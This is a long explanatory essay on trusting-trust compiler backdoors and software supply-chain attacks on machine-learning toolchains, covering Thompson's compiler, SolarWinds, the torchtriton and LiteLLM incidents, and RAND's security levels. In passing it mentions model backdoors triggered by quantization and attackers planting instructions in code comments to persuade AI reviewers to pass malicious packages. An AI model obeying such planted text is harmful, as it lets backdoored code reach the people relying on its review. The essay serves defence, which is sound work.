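# Trusting-trust attacks on machine-learning toolchains, dependencies and accelerator firmware

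## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that its source code does not show

A trusting-trust attack makes a tool for building software alter what it builds, including later copies of the tool itself, while all the source code stays clean. The name comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed text of Ken Thompson's 1983 Turing Award lecture, which described a compiler that planted a backdoor in the Unix login program. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, in this case a particular password. The compiler kept planting the backdoor after Thompson had removed every trace of it from the compiler's source code.

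AI companies depend on a long toolchain, the programs that turn source code and data into a trained, running model. Thompson's argument applies to every tool in it that handles other programs.

### Source code, binaries and compilers that compile themselves

Programmers write and read programs as text, called source code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that the processor runs and that few people can read easily. Someone who reviews the source code of a login program therefore learns what the running program does only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

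A compiler is itself a program, and its source code was usually compiled by an earlier version of the same compiler. Rust is a typical case. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *What Bootstrapping does* explains that the first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, but that developers now build each compiler with a slightly older one. Their build script downloads a recent ready-made compiler, called stage 0, and uses it to compile the new source code. The result, stage 1, compiles the same source code again to produce stage 2, the compiler that users install. Each Rust compiler therefore descends from a long series of earlier binaries. If one of those binaries added something to its output that had no basis in the source code, later compilers could inherit the addition.

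### Thompson's three steps

Thompson began with the student puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A single print statement can't hold the whole program, because it would have to hold itself. Instead, the program stores the rest of its code as data and prints that data twice, once in coded form to recreate the stored data and once as plain text to recreate the code around it. Thompson noted that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it copies along with everything else.

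Thompson's second step showed that a compiler's binary can contain facts that its source code does not. In the language C, programmers write `\n` for a new line, and Thompson imagined adding `\v` for a vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. The natural way to add it to the compiler's source code is a line that amounts to "on reading `\v`, produce `\v`". The existing compiler rejects that line because `\v` has no meaning to it yet. So the programmer first writes "on reading `\v`, produce 11", compiles the compiler, and installs the new binary. The new binary accepts the original line, so the programmer can now use it in place of the one with the number. The number 11 then appears nowhere in the source code, but it remains in the binary, and each compiler binary copies it into the next one it compiles. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. It is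 a harmless convenience of writing a compiler in its own language.

Thompson added a test to the compiler that checks whether the source code matches a pattern from the login program. If it does, the compiler produces altered code that accepts either the user's real password or a fixed password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this test, so he added a second one that matches the compiler itself. When the second test matches, the compiler inserts both tests into its output, using the self-reproducing trick to supply their text. Thompson then had to compile the altered source code just once, install the resulting binary, and put the clean source code back. From then on, the installed binary compiles the clean compiler source into a compiler that contains both tests, and the clean login source into a login program with a backdoor.

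For forty years most people knew Thompson's backdoor only from the simplified diagrams in his lecture. The programmer Russ Cox then obtained the original code from Thompson and printed it, with notes on each part, in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023). The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It checks each line of text as the compiler reads it, without analyzing the program as a whole. After the exact line in the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds a few statements that also accept the password "codenih". It identifies the compiler by three distinctive lines in order, adds calls to its own functions after two of them, and writes out its own text at the end of the file. It does nothing when a programmer has the compiler print this intermediate text, where the additions would be visible.

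Cox ran the code on a simulator of 1975 Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the tampered one 12,918. When he used the tampered compiler to compile the clean source code, it produced another compiler of 12,918 bytes. The two tampered compilers differed in only six bytes, because each binary contained the name of its source file and those names were different. After one more round of compiling, the new compiler was identical to the one that had produced it. He then installed the tampered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

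Cox also wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler, to show that the attack works on more than small, old systems. This version wraps the routine that reads source files. After he discarded his changes and reinstalled the compiler from clean source, a program that should have printed "hello, world" still printed "backdoored!".

A weakness of this method is that it must recognize the compiler's source code, which changes over the years. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a large enough change would stop the pattern from matching, so the backdoor would stop reproducing without being exposed. Their own attack avoids this problem by working through a build tool that never inspects source code.

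### From an Air Force report to a working prototype

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, and asked his readers for the reference. It was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), by the Air Force officers Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Multics was a time-sharing operating system that Honeywell sold, and the Air Force wanted to know whether a single Multics machine could serve users with secret and top secret clearances at the Pentagon. Between March 1972 and June 1973, a small team tried to break into Multics and succeeded.

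Karger and Schell came to the idea of tampering with a compiler through a problem they had met as attackers. Patching a binary leaves no mark in the source code, but the patch disappears when someone recompiles that part of the system. They had nearly lost a trap door (their word for a backdoor) this way. They had put it in one routine of the Multics system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then moved it to another when they learned that programmers were about to modify and recompile the first. A careful owner could remove such patches by regularly recompiling everything, but Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could put the trap door in the compiler. Most of the Multics supervisor was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. A tampered compiler could therefore patch the supervisor each time it compiled the supervisor's code, and could insert the same tampering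 into any new version of the compiler that it compiled.

Karger and Schell described this attack but did not build it, though they did make ordinary patches to binaries. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recalls that they put a deliberately harmless trap door, one instruction away from working, into the system on which Honeywell prepared its next release. Honeywell then delivered the trap door to the Pentagon. The 1974 report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an intensive audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error code.

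Thompson was apparently the first to make the compiler version work. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, because it does not run on the Unix release of June 1974 and its files are dated June 1975. A year before the lecture, Thompson's colleague Ritchie (1982) wrote in *Joy of reproduction*, a message to an online discussion group, that they had installed the code on another system at Bell Labs. It lasted several months there, until someone happened to copy a clean binary from a different machine.

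Thompson remembers the end differently. In Thompson (2021), *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, he wrote that the group with the tampered compiler recompiled it twice and saw it grow by one byte each time. They then experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part. The extra byte came from his own bug, and he was not sure that they ever understood what they had found. Douglas McIlroy, another Bell Labs veteran, gives them more credit and says that they found the Trojan horse without looking for it. After comparing many accounts, Cox favors the version in which the compiler grew and identifies the victims as the Programmer's Workbench group, beyond which the compiler never spread.

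This episode offers little reassurance. The prototype was noticed because of a mistake that a later attacker need not repeat, and the code that Cox published no longer contains that mistake. The episode is also little evidence of how long such a backdoor would last today, since it was one trial among colleagues on a small system that changed from month to month.

### What hashes and signatures show

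Most checks that people run on software use hashes or signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A developer publishes a file with its hash, and a user downloads the file and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the user has the same bytes that the developer had.

A matching hash does not show whether those bytes are harmless. In January 2021 the security company CrowdStrike published *SUNSPOT*, its analysis of the malware that attackers had used against SolarWinds, a maker of network-monitoring software. *SUNSPOT* lists hashes of malicious files so that administrators can search for them. A match with one of these hashes is excellent evidence that a file is dangerous, but only because someone already knew what the file does. Different hashes don't show that two programs behave differently, either. In Cox's experiment, the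 six bytes of file name would have given two compilers different hashes although they behaved alike.

A user could check every hash without detecting the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. The source code would match its published hash because it is clean, and the binary would match if the developer had computed its published hash from a binary that was already tampered with.

A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a file. It adds the signer's identity to the fingerprint, so anyone can verify that this key-holder signed exactly these bytes, but it cannot show that the key-holder knew what was in them. In the SolarWinds case, again, Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the company digitally signed the updates containing the attackers' backdoor and sent them to customers through its normal update process. The signature was genuine, so every customer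 who checked it correctly confirmed that SolarWinds had signed the updates.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reproduces a note from the developers of Qubes, an operating system built for security. They verify signatures on everything they build from, but concede that a properly signed package may still contain a backdoor because its developer was malicious, was coerced, or had a compromised laptop.

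### The machine-learning stack and three grades of tampering

A researcher's training script depends on a great deal of other people's work. It calls on packages, ready-made libraries that developers mostly download from public repositories, and opens model files and datasets, often from strangers. Data loaders read the training examples and feed them to the model. A deep-learning compiler turns the model's computation graph into fast code for particular hardware, and a runtime executes the operations. These run on top of the drivers and the operating system, which in turn rely on firmware, low-level software that runs on the controllers of the graphics processors (GPUs) and the server. Much of this software arrives as binaries that somebody else compiled with tools the researcher has never seen. Thompson remarked that he could as well have chosen an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode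 for his demonstration, and that such tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

Attacks on a stack like this can be sorted into three grades according to what it takes to find them.

In a grade 1 attack, a component is malicious in a way that inspection would reveal, and the attacker relies on nobody inspecting it. For example, a package with a plausible name contains code that steals passwords, or a model file contains a command that runs when someone opens it. Most known incidents in machine learning are grade 1.

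In grade 2, the source code is clean but the binary doesn't match it, so reading the source code can't reveal the backdoor. The SolarWinds attack was an example. CrowdStrike found that the malware on the company's build server checked every second whether a build was running. If the build was of the Orion product, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, waited for the build to finish, and restored the original. It first compared hashes to make sure that its replacement fitted the file it was about to overwrite, since a failed build would have led the developers to investigate.

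An attacker can also achieve the same result through the developer's own tools. According to Wheeler's page, attackers in 2015 persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming environment. By one estimate, the counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. In a campaign Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, attackers made a one-line change to the programming environment at several games companies so that it used a tampered library instead of Microsoft's. In all these cases, rebuilding the same source code with clean tools on a clean machine would have produced a clean program.

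In grade 3, the binary differs from clean source code and the tampering also reproduces itself in later builds. Only grade 3 is Thompson's attack. The difference matters most for recovery, because the owner can fix a grade 2 attack by replacing the bad tool with one rebuilt from its source code, but in a grade 3 attack the tool that does the rebuilding puts the tampering back. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses this problem by using a second, independent compiler.

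Known cases of grade 3 are very rare outside demonstrations. The closest large-scale case is Induc, malware from 2009 that targeted Delphi, a programming system for Windows. According to the security firm Sophos's analysis in iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language*, an infected program looked for a copy of Delphi on the machine and replaced one of its library files, after which every program that Delphi compiled there carried the infection. Kaspersky knew of no earlier attempt to infect a compiler's service files directly. Induc falls short of grade 3 because it spread when somebody ran an infected program on another developer's machine, rather than passing from one version of the compiler to the next through a rebuild. Wheeler's page also quotes a programmer who remembered a former graduate student's compiler that re-infected itself whenever anyone recompiled it and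 also opened a login backdoor. That compiler would qualify as grade 3, but one person's recollection is weak evidence.

How far should the shortage of cases reassure anyone? Somewhat, I'd be tempted to answer for thieves and hardly at all for states.

People find grade 1 tampering because it leaves something to read, while grade 3 tampering leaves nothing in the places where they usually look. The shortage of known grade 3 cases may also mean that such attacks are rare, since, as Cox notes, "there are far easier ways to mount a supply chain attack". That is a good reason to expect few of them from criminals who want passwords quickly, but a weaker reason to expect few from an intelligence service that wants access for years. Karger and Schell estimated that a compiler trap door would cost perhaps five times as much as their own attacks, and added that even several hundred times as much would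 be "nominal to a foreign agent".

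## Listing what a training run trusts and choosing the attacker to plan for

An attacker with years to work can start anywhere in the toolchain, so a defender has to begin by trying to list the trusted base, which is every component that could defeat the system's security if it were malicious. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the system depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to believe it is safe.

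### The trusted base of one fine-tuning job

Consider a company that wants to fine-tune an open-weight model. It downloads a model that someone else published and trains it further on its own examples. It uses PyTorch, a popular framework for training neural networks, on a rented server with NVIDIA GPUs.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) sorts the parts of an AI system into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. These categories are a reasonable guide to where to look, but an engineer can only check specific files and versions, which they find by working down from the training script.

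Python's package manager, pip, lists the name and version of every installed package. A default Linux install of PyTorch 2.7, released in April 2025, includes about two dozen other packages, fourteen of them from NVIDIA. The usual libraries for loading language models and datasets add a few dozen more. The engineer also records a hash of each file the script opens, such as the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the training examples. Linux can list the binary libraries that a running program has loaded, including any that pip did not install. NVIDIA's command-line tool prints the driver version and some firmware versions, but it gets them through the driver, so a malicious driver could supply false ones.

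A customer renting a server can inspect roughly this much of it. Below that are the provider's virtualization software and the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets the provider restart the server, reinstall it and update its firmware remotely. The customer usually has to rely on what the provider says about both.

The trusted base also includes the machine that compiled each item and the account that uploaded it, although neither is on the server. A complete inventory of a SolarWinds customer's computers would have included Orion but not the build server that the attackers had compromised. Machine-learning frameworks are exposed in the same way. Smith and Ingram cite researchers who reported in 2024 that misconfigurations in TensorFlow's automated build system would have let an attacker take over build machines and publish malicious releases.

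Conversion steps belong on the list too, including quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram point to experiments in which the small errors from quantization act as the trigger, so the model misbehaves only after the user converts it.

The table gives the result for the company's job. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and Triton is the deep-learning compiler that comes with PyTorch.

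| Layer | Is the source public? | Who signs it? | Can an outsider rebuild it? | What could it alter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | Almost always | Often nobody; some projects publish signed build records | Usually, though not always bit for bit | Anything the job's user account can reach, including data, saved weights and passwords |
| Model and data files | The weights are, but often not the data and code behind them | Usually nobody | Rarely | The fine-tuned model's behaviour; in some file formats, anything a package could |
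| Framework binaries (PyTorch) | Yes | Often nobody; the repository publishes a hash | Yes, but seldom bit for bit | The calculations in training, and the saved weights |
| Deep-learning compiler (Triton) | Yes, except for an NVIDIA assembler | Often nobody | All but the assembler | The results of any GPU code it produces |
| CUDA libraries and driver | Mostly not | NVIDIA, for driver packages | Only the public parts | The results of GPU operations; through the driver, the whole operating system |
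| GPU firmware | No | NVIDIA | No | The GPU's memory, its results and its reports about itself |
| Server management controller | Sometimes | The server's maker or the cloud provider | Seldom | The boot firmware and operating system, even after a reinstall |

Only some of the software that a training run trusts has public source code. Since 2022 NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, but that part loads a large firmware file that NVIDIA releases only as a signed binary. The libraries that do much of the arithmetic in training, cuBLAS and cuDNN, are closed. Triton's source code is public, but Triton passes its output to a closed NVIDIA assembler, which writes the final GPU instructions. An engineer who read and rebuilt everything with public source code would therefore still depend on closed code for nearly every calculation on the GPU.

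### RAND's attackers and security levels

No company can examine all seven rows with equal care, and how much care each one deserves depends on who might attack. The usual terms for describing attackers come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024). It defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill, staff and existing access behind an operation. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attack.

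The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Experts then helped them score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. In general, a countermeasure went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. The levels are cumulative, and the table shows only the measures for suppliers and hardware.

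| Level and class | Attacker | Added measures for software and hardware supply |
|---|---|---|
| SL1, OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Review a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2, OC2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3, OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Keep an inventory of software; bring suppliers up to the organization's own security |
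| SL4, OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Use only software that meets level 3 of SLSA, a graded standard for secure builds; audit the source code of hardware |
| SL5, OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Accept software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

The upper rows of this second table are more reliable than the lower ones because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the two highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND itself judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

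RAND designed the levels to address theft. Its report covers malicious suppliers as one route to the weights, but leaves out poisoned training data and the protection of a model's integrity. Several of the strictest measures, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave a server, work by making it hard to copy terabytes out. They are less suited to stopping a saboteur, who only has to get one altered file in and may have the company's own staff install it as part of an update. SL3 does include frequent comparisons of each system with a "gold image", a stored copy of its approved configuration. But if the tampering happened before the approval, the system will still match the image, just as a compiler will match its hash if someone tampered with it before the developer computed the hash.

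*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to research ideas, again focusing on theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, extends them to tampering. It makes integrity an explicit goal and includes the inputs that an attacker could poison or backdoor among the assets to protect. It describes an OC5 attacker as about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

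The draft by Thiergart and colleagues permits only signed code on the GPUs and other accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights, and requires testing before anyone signs it. Buyers must also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the firmware check rejects unsigned code. These rules are good against someone who slips in unapproved code but weaker against a SolarWinds-style attack, in which the company itself approves and signs the tampered binary. Thiergart and colleagues also require automated screening and human review of incoming data, but concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

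### What state attackers have done

Most of the work behind the SolarWinds attack, a grade 2 case, was preparation. According to SolarWinds' account, reported by Krebs on Security, the intruders entered its development environment on September 4, 2019, and soon began testing ways to inject code. The malware on the build server was called SUNSPOT, and the copy that CrowdStrike analyzed dates from February 20, 2020, more than five months after the intruders got in. The public learned of the operation in December 2020.

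CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT. The attackers surrounded their added code with instructions that suppress compiler warnings, disguised an encrypted log as a VMware file, and included a signal that would stop the malware without leaving a build half altered. SUNSPOT restarted whenever the build server did and could alter each new release, so the attackers didn't need a self-reproducing compiler.

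CrowdStrike did not say who was responsible for SUNSPOT, but MITRE, a non-profit that catalogs attackers' methods, attributes it to APT29 in an entry that Glexia reproduces. The American and British governments identify APT29 with Russia's foreign intelligence service. SecurityWeek reported that as many as 18,000 customers installed the backdoored updates, but that the attackers chose only a few hundred of them to receive further tools.

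State attackers have also worked beneath the operating system. In 2015 Kaspersky described a module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives from many leading brands. It belonged to a group that Kaspersky named the Equation Group and that many outside experts link to the US National Security Agency. The altered firmware survived erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it could keep a hidden storage area. Writing the module required detailed knowledge of each manufacturer's undocumented commands. Kaspersky found it on very few machines, presumably because the group saved it for valuable targets.

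The disk implant fits grade 2 best, since the firmware no longer matched what the manufacturer had built but did not pass the tampering on through later builds. It still defeated the ordinary repair, as a grade 3 compiler does. Malicious disk firmware could in principle also defeat hash checks, because a disk's controller handles every byte that a program reads from the disk. It could return the clean file to a program that computes hashes and an altered one when the machine starts.

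On March 31, 2026, a maintainer's account was enough for an attacker to publish two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library downloaded more than 100 million times a week. The attack lasted three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz et al., 2026) attributes it to a financially motivated North Korean group. The malicious versions pulled in a second package, whose installation script fetched a backdoor suited to the victim's operating system. The script then tried to delete itself and restore a clean configuration file, so an engineer who inspected the folder afterwards could easily have missed the attack.

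AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the axios attack, with medium confidence, to earlier attacks on the libraries debug and chalk. In all three cases the attackers got in by deceiving a maintainer. The debug and chalk attack reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. AWS also found what looks like a rehearsal from March 2025, a package called typo-crypto. Its malicious code ran only on an input beginning with 0098273, so ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed it.

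Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*, reported that Microsoft had linked the same group to an attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a campaign that had also reached Python code. In 375 repositories, the security firm SafeDep found a Python loader that used transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to fetch and run code.

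A fine-tuning job does not normally install axios or chalk, but the laptop of someone who can publish a Python package may well have them. Attackers have also hit machine-learning packages directly, including torchtriton in 2022 and LiteLLM in 2026.

These package attacks are all grade 1 because the malicious code was available to read. But AWS describes techniques that make reading it less useful. Some attackers split one malicious routine among several packages that each look harmless. Others keep the decryption key on a server, so a reviewer who reads every line can see that something is hidden but not what it does. AWS also expects attackers to plant instructions in comments and documentation meant to persuade AI reviewers to pass the code.

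No public report shows a state using a grade 3 attack. Lack of access probably doesn't explain this. The attack that Malka and colleagues demonstrated begins with one altered program in the bootstrap seed, the ready-made binaries from which a Linux distribution first builds its other tools. They suggest that an attacker could get it there by deceiving the maintainers who approve new seeds. The axios attackers also deceived a maintainer, and whoever planted the xz utils backdoor first contributed to the project for more than two years, becoming a maintainer in that time. Grade 3 would need more engineering than either attack, but the disk firmware suggests that a state can supply it. States may have found grades 1 and 2 sufficient, or they may have been careful enough to keep grade 3 attacks secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state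 operations they knew of had never become public.

### Which rows need more than routine checks

Routine checks include installing fixed versions, comparing hashes and verifying signatures where they exist. They are probably enough against OC1 and OC2 for every row of the trusted-base table, with most of the effort going to packages and model files, because anyone can publish those.

At OC3, someone should also read new packages before installing them and find out who controls the accounts and build machines behind PyTorch and Triton. The North Korean package attacks mostly call for defenses at this level, even though a state carried them out, because RAND's classes describe an operation's resources and deceiving a maintainer doesn't require many.

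Planning for an OC4 attacker changes the middle of the table. After SolarWinds, reading source code isn't enough to establish that any compiled component is safe, so somebody has to rebuild the framework, the compiler and the public part of the driver on separate machines and compare the results. The disk implant is a reason to also check GPU firmware and the management controller, using methods that don't depend on the operating system above them.

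The rows left for OC5 are the ones an outsider cannot rebuild at all. NVIDIA's signature on its GPU firmware shows that NVIDIA approved it, which offers little protection against an attacker who is inside NVIDIA or can compel it. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so that processor and its firmware must be trusted too. A company facing OC5 would have to negotiate for access to the closed parts, find hardware it can examine, or accept the risk.

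The company in the example is unlikely to be one of a major state's top targets. It could still receive a state's backdoor through a supplier attacked for access to other customers, as thousands of SolarWinds customers did despite being of no interest to the attackers. A sensible plan is to defend its own accounts, data and scripts against OC3 and, for shared components such as PyTorch and the driver, to prefer ones that somebody has checked against OC4. A laboratory training one of the world's most capable models has to plan for OC5 throughout.

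## Installing packages: what hashes, signatures and build records prove

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository that anyone can upload to and that pip installs from by default. The company with the fine-tuning job could apply six controls, roughly in this order: fix the index each package comes from, pin versions and hashes, verify signatures, verify build records, wait before adopting new releases, and install and build in isolation. Each control proves only a narrow fact about a file, and a malicious package can often satisfy it.

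### Fixing where each package comes from

Every day, PyTorch compiles experimental versions called nightly builds from its newest source code and publishes them on its own package index. In 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of the Triton compiler. PyTorch hosted torchtriton on the same index but had not registered the name on PyPI, and in December somebody else registered it there.

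The usual command for installing a nightly build gave pip both indexes to search. Pip collects the versions it finds on all the indexes and normally installs the one with the highest version number. This differs slightly from PyTorch's (2022) account of the incident, which said that "the PyPI index takes precedence". Under pip's rule, a stranger can displace a private package by uploading a higher-numbered one with the same name to PyPI, a technique called dependency confusion. The security researcher Alex Birsan had made it widely known in 2021, after using it to run code inside more than 35 companies.

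Anyone who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30, 2022 could have received the malicious torchtriton package. PyTorch learned of it at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on December 30 and warned users the next day. Stable releases were unaffected. The package contained a compiled program that ran when code imported Triton. PyTorch did not import Triton by default, so some people installed the malware without running it.

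Once running, the program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the working directory and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It read the list of user accounts, the Git configuration, the contents of the SSH key folder, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, skipping any file of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find internet addresses, which many firewalls let through. BleepingComputer reported more than 2,300 downloads in a week. That number is a poor guide to how many machines lost data, since it would include automated downloads and people who never imported Triton.

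The uploader presented this as research. *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, quotes a notice on the PyPI page saying that the package was there "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the uploader later said that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. That may be true, but collecting a machine's name would have been enough to demonstrate the vulnerability, and the program also took private keys. Nobody else can confirm the deletion, so victims had to replace their keys anyway.

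PyTorch withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. It also registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack, and asked PyPI's security team for ownership of the old name. A placeholder protects only one name, so a company with many private packages is better off giving pip a single index, usually an internal mirror where someone has decided the source for each package name. Another solution is the installer uv, which by default stops at the first index that has a package with the right name.

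Fixing the index proves that a file came from the chosen repository. It leaves open who put the file there.

### Pinning versions and hashes

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. A stricter form uses a lockfile, which lists a version and a hash for every package, including dependencies. In hash-checking mode, pip refuses any file whose hash is not in the lockfile. A successful installation then proves that the files match those that were recorded when the lockfile was written, even if an attacker has since taken over the package index or the network.

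Some LiteLLM users saw the benefit of pinned dependencies in March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source package that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 providers' models. Many companies run it as a gateway server that holds their keys for all those providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), a malicious version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards, and both stayed up for about 40 minutes. Even so, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the two releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organizations. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, repeats LiteLLM's explanation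 that the image pinned its dependencies.

LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, a security scanner. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build script always installed the newest Trivy, without pinning it or checking a hash. On March 19, a hacking group called TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy release. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the security researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's build pipeline to the Trivy attack. BoostSecurity also describes how the group tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Anyone with enough access can move a tag to different code, so a project that pinned the add-on by tag could still have received the malicious version, which pinning by hash would have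 prevented.

A lockfile for Python packages does not cover a scanner that a script installs separately. It can also omit the tools that pip downloads to build a package from source, so cautious teams accept only wheels, which are prebuilt packages.

The hashes in a lockfile usually come from a program that downloads each package and computes them, so a package that was malicious from the start will pass the hash check. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* notes that LiteLLM 1.82.8 passed all the standard integrity checks because the attackers had published it with legitimate credentials.

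### Verifying signatures

A signature could have exposed the March releases if LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key the attackers lacked and users had required that signature. Few Python projects offered such signatures. PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an old encryption standard, until May 2023. It dropped them after an audit found that only 36 percent of the keys behind recent signatures could still be used for a meaningful check.

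Sigstore is a free service for signing files without having to look after keys. The signer, a person or build service, first proves its identity through an existing account, for example on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The signer uses the key once and deletes it, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. A user checks that the signature matches the file, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that the log contains the entry. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing Docker images, also supports the older method, in which the project stores its own key.

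Either method still proves only who approved the file. Sigstore makes theft harder because there is no long-lived key to steal, and its log can help a project notice signatures it never made. But a thief who takes over the signer's account can still get a valid signature.

### Verifying build records

A build record is a signed statement of which source and which build system produced a file. PyPI has accepted these records since November 2024 and calls them attestations. They usually accompany Trusted Publishing, in which a project tells PyPI which repository and which workflow (a script that GitHub runs automatically) may upload its packages. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a token that identifies it, and PyPI exchanges the token for an upload permission that expires within minutes. Maintainers no longer need a permanent upload key like the one the March attackers stole.

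SLSA, the standard that RAND's SL4 relies on, grades build records by how hard they are to forge. At level 1 a record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service has to produce and sign it. At level 3 the service must also keep builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps, so an attacker who controls the build script still can't forge the record.

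Attackers may not need to falsify a build record, because they can change what the project's build script does. The build service will then correctly record that it ran that script. Under SLSA, the record should also list what the build downloaded, but through level 3 SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete.

The user also has to decide in advance which repository and workflow the record should name, because anyone can build a malicious package in their own repository and get a valid record for it. When PyPI introduced attestations, pip did not check them during installation, so users who wanted this protection had to run a separate tool.

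Trusted Publishing does not always stop an attacker who has compromised developer accounts. LiteLLM adopted it after March, and in October such an attacker used it to publish a malicious version. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, had reasoned in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) that a compromised developer account could not publish a malicious version of its packages, because they could reach PyPI only through its workflow.

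### How LiteLLM's pipeline signed a malicious release

Besides changing how it uploaded packages, LiteLLM had other security measures in place on October 21. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, an account written for the Korean PyTorch community, lists a separate repository for releases, immutable Docker Hub tags, and Cosign signatures on Docker images.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' final report, traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On October 10 the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub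 organization. With that token they ran workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a different source. They first proposed the change but could not get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) identifies the new source as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.

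LiteLLM normally also required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though more noticeably.

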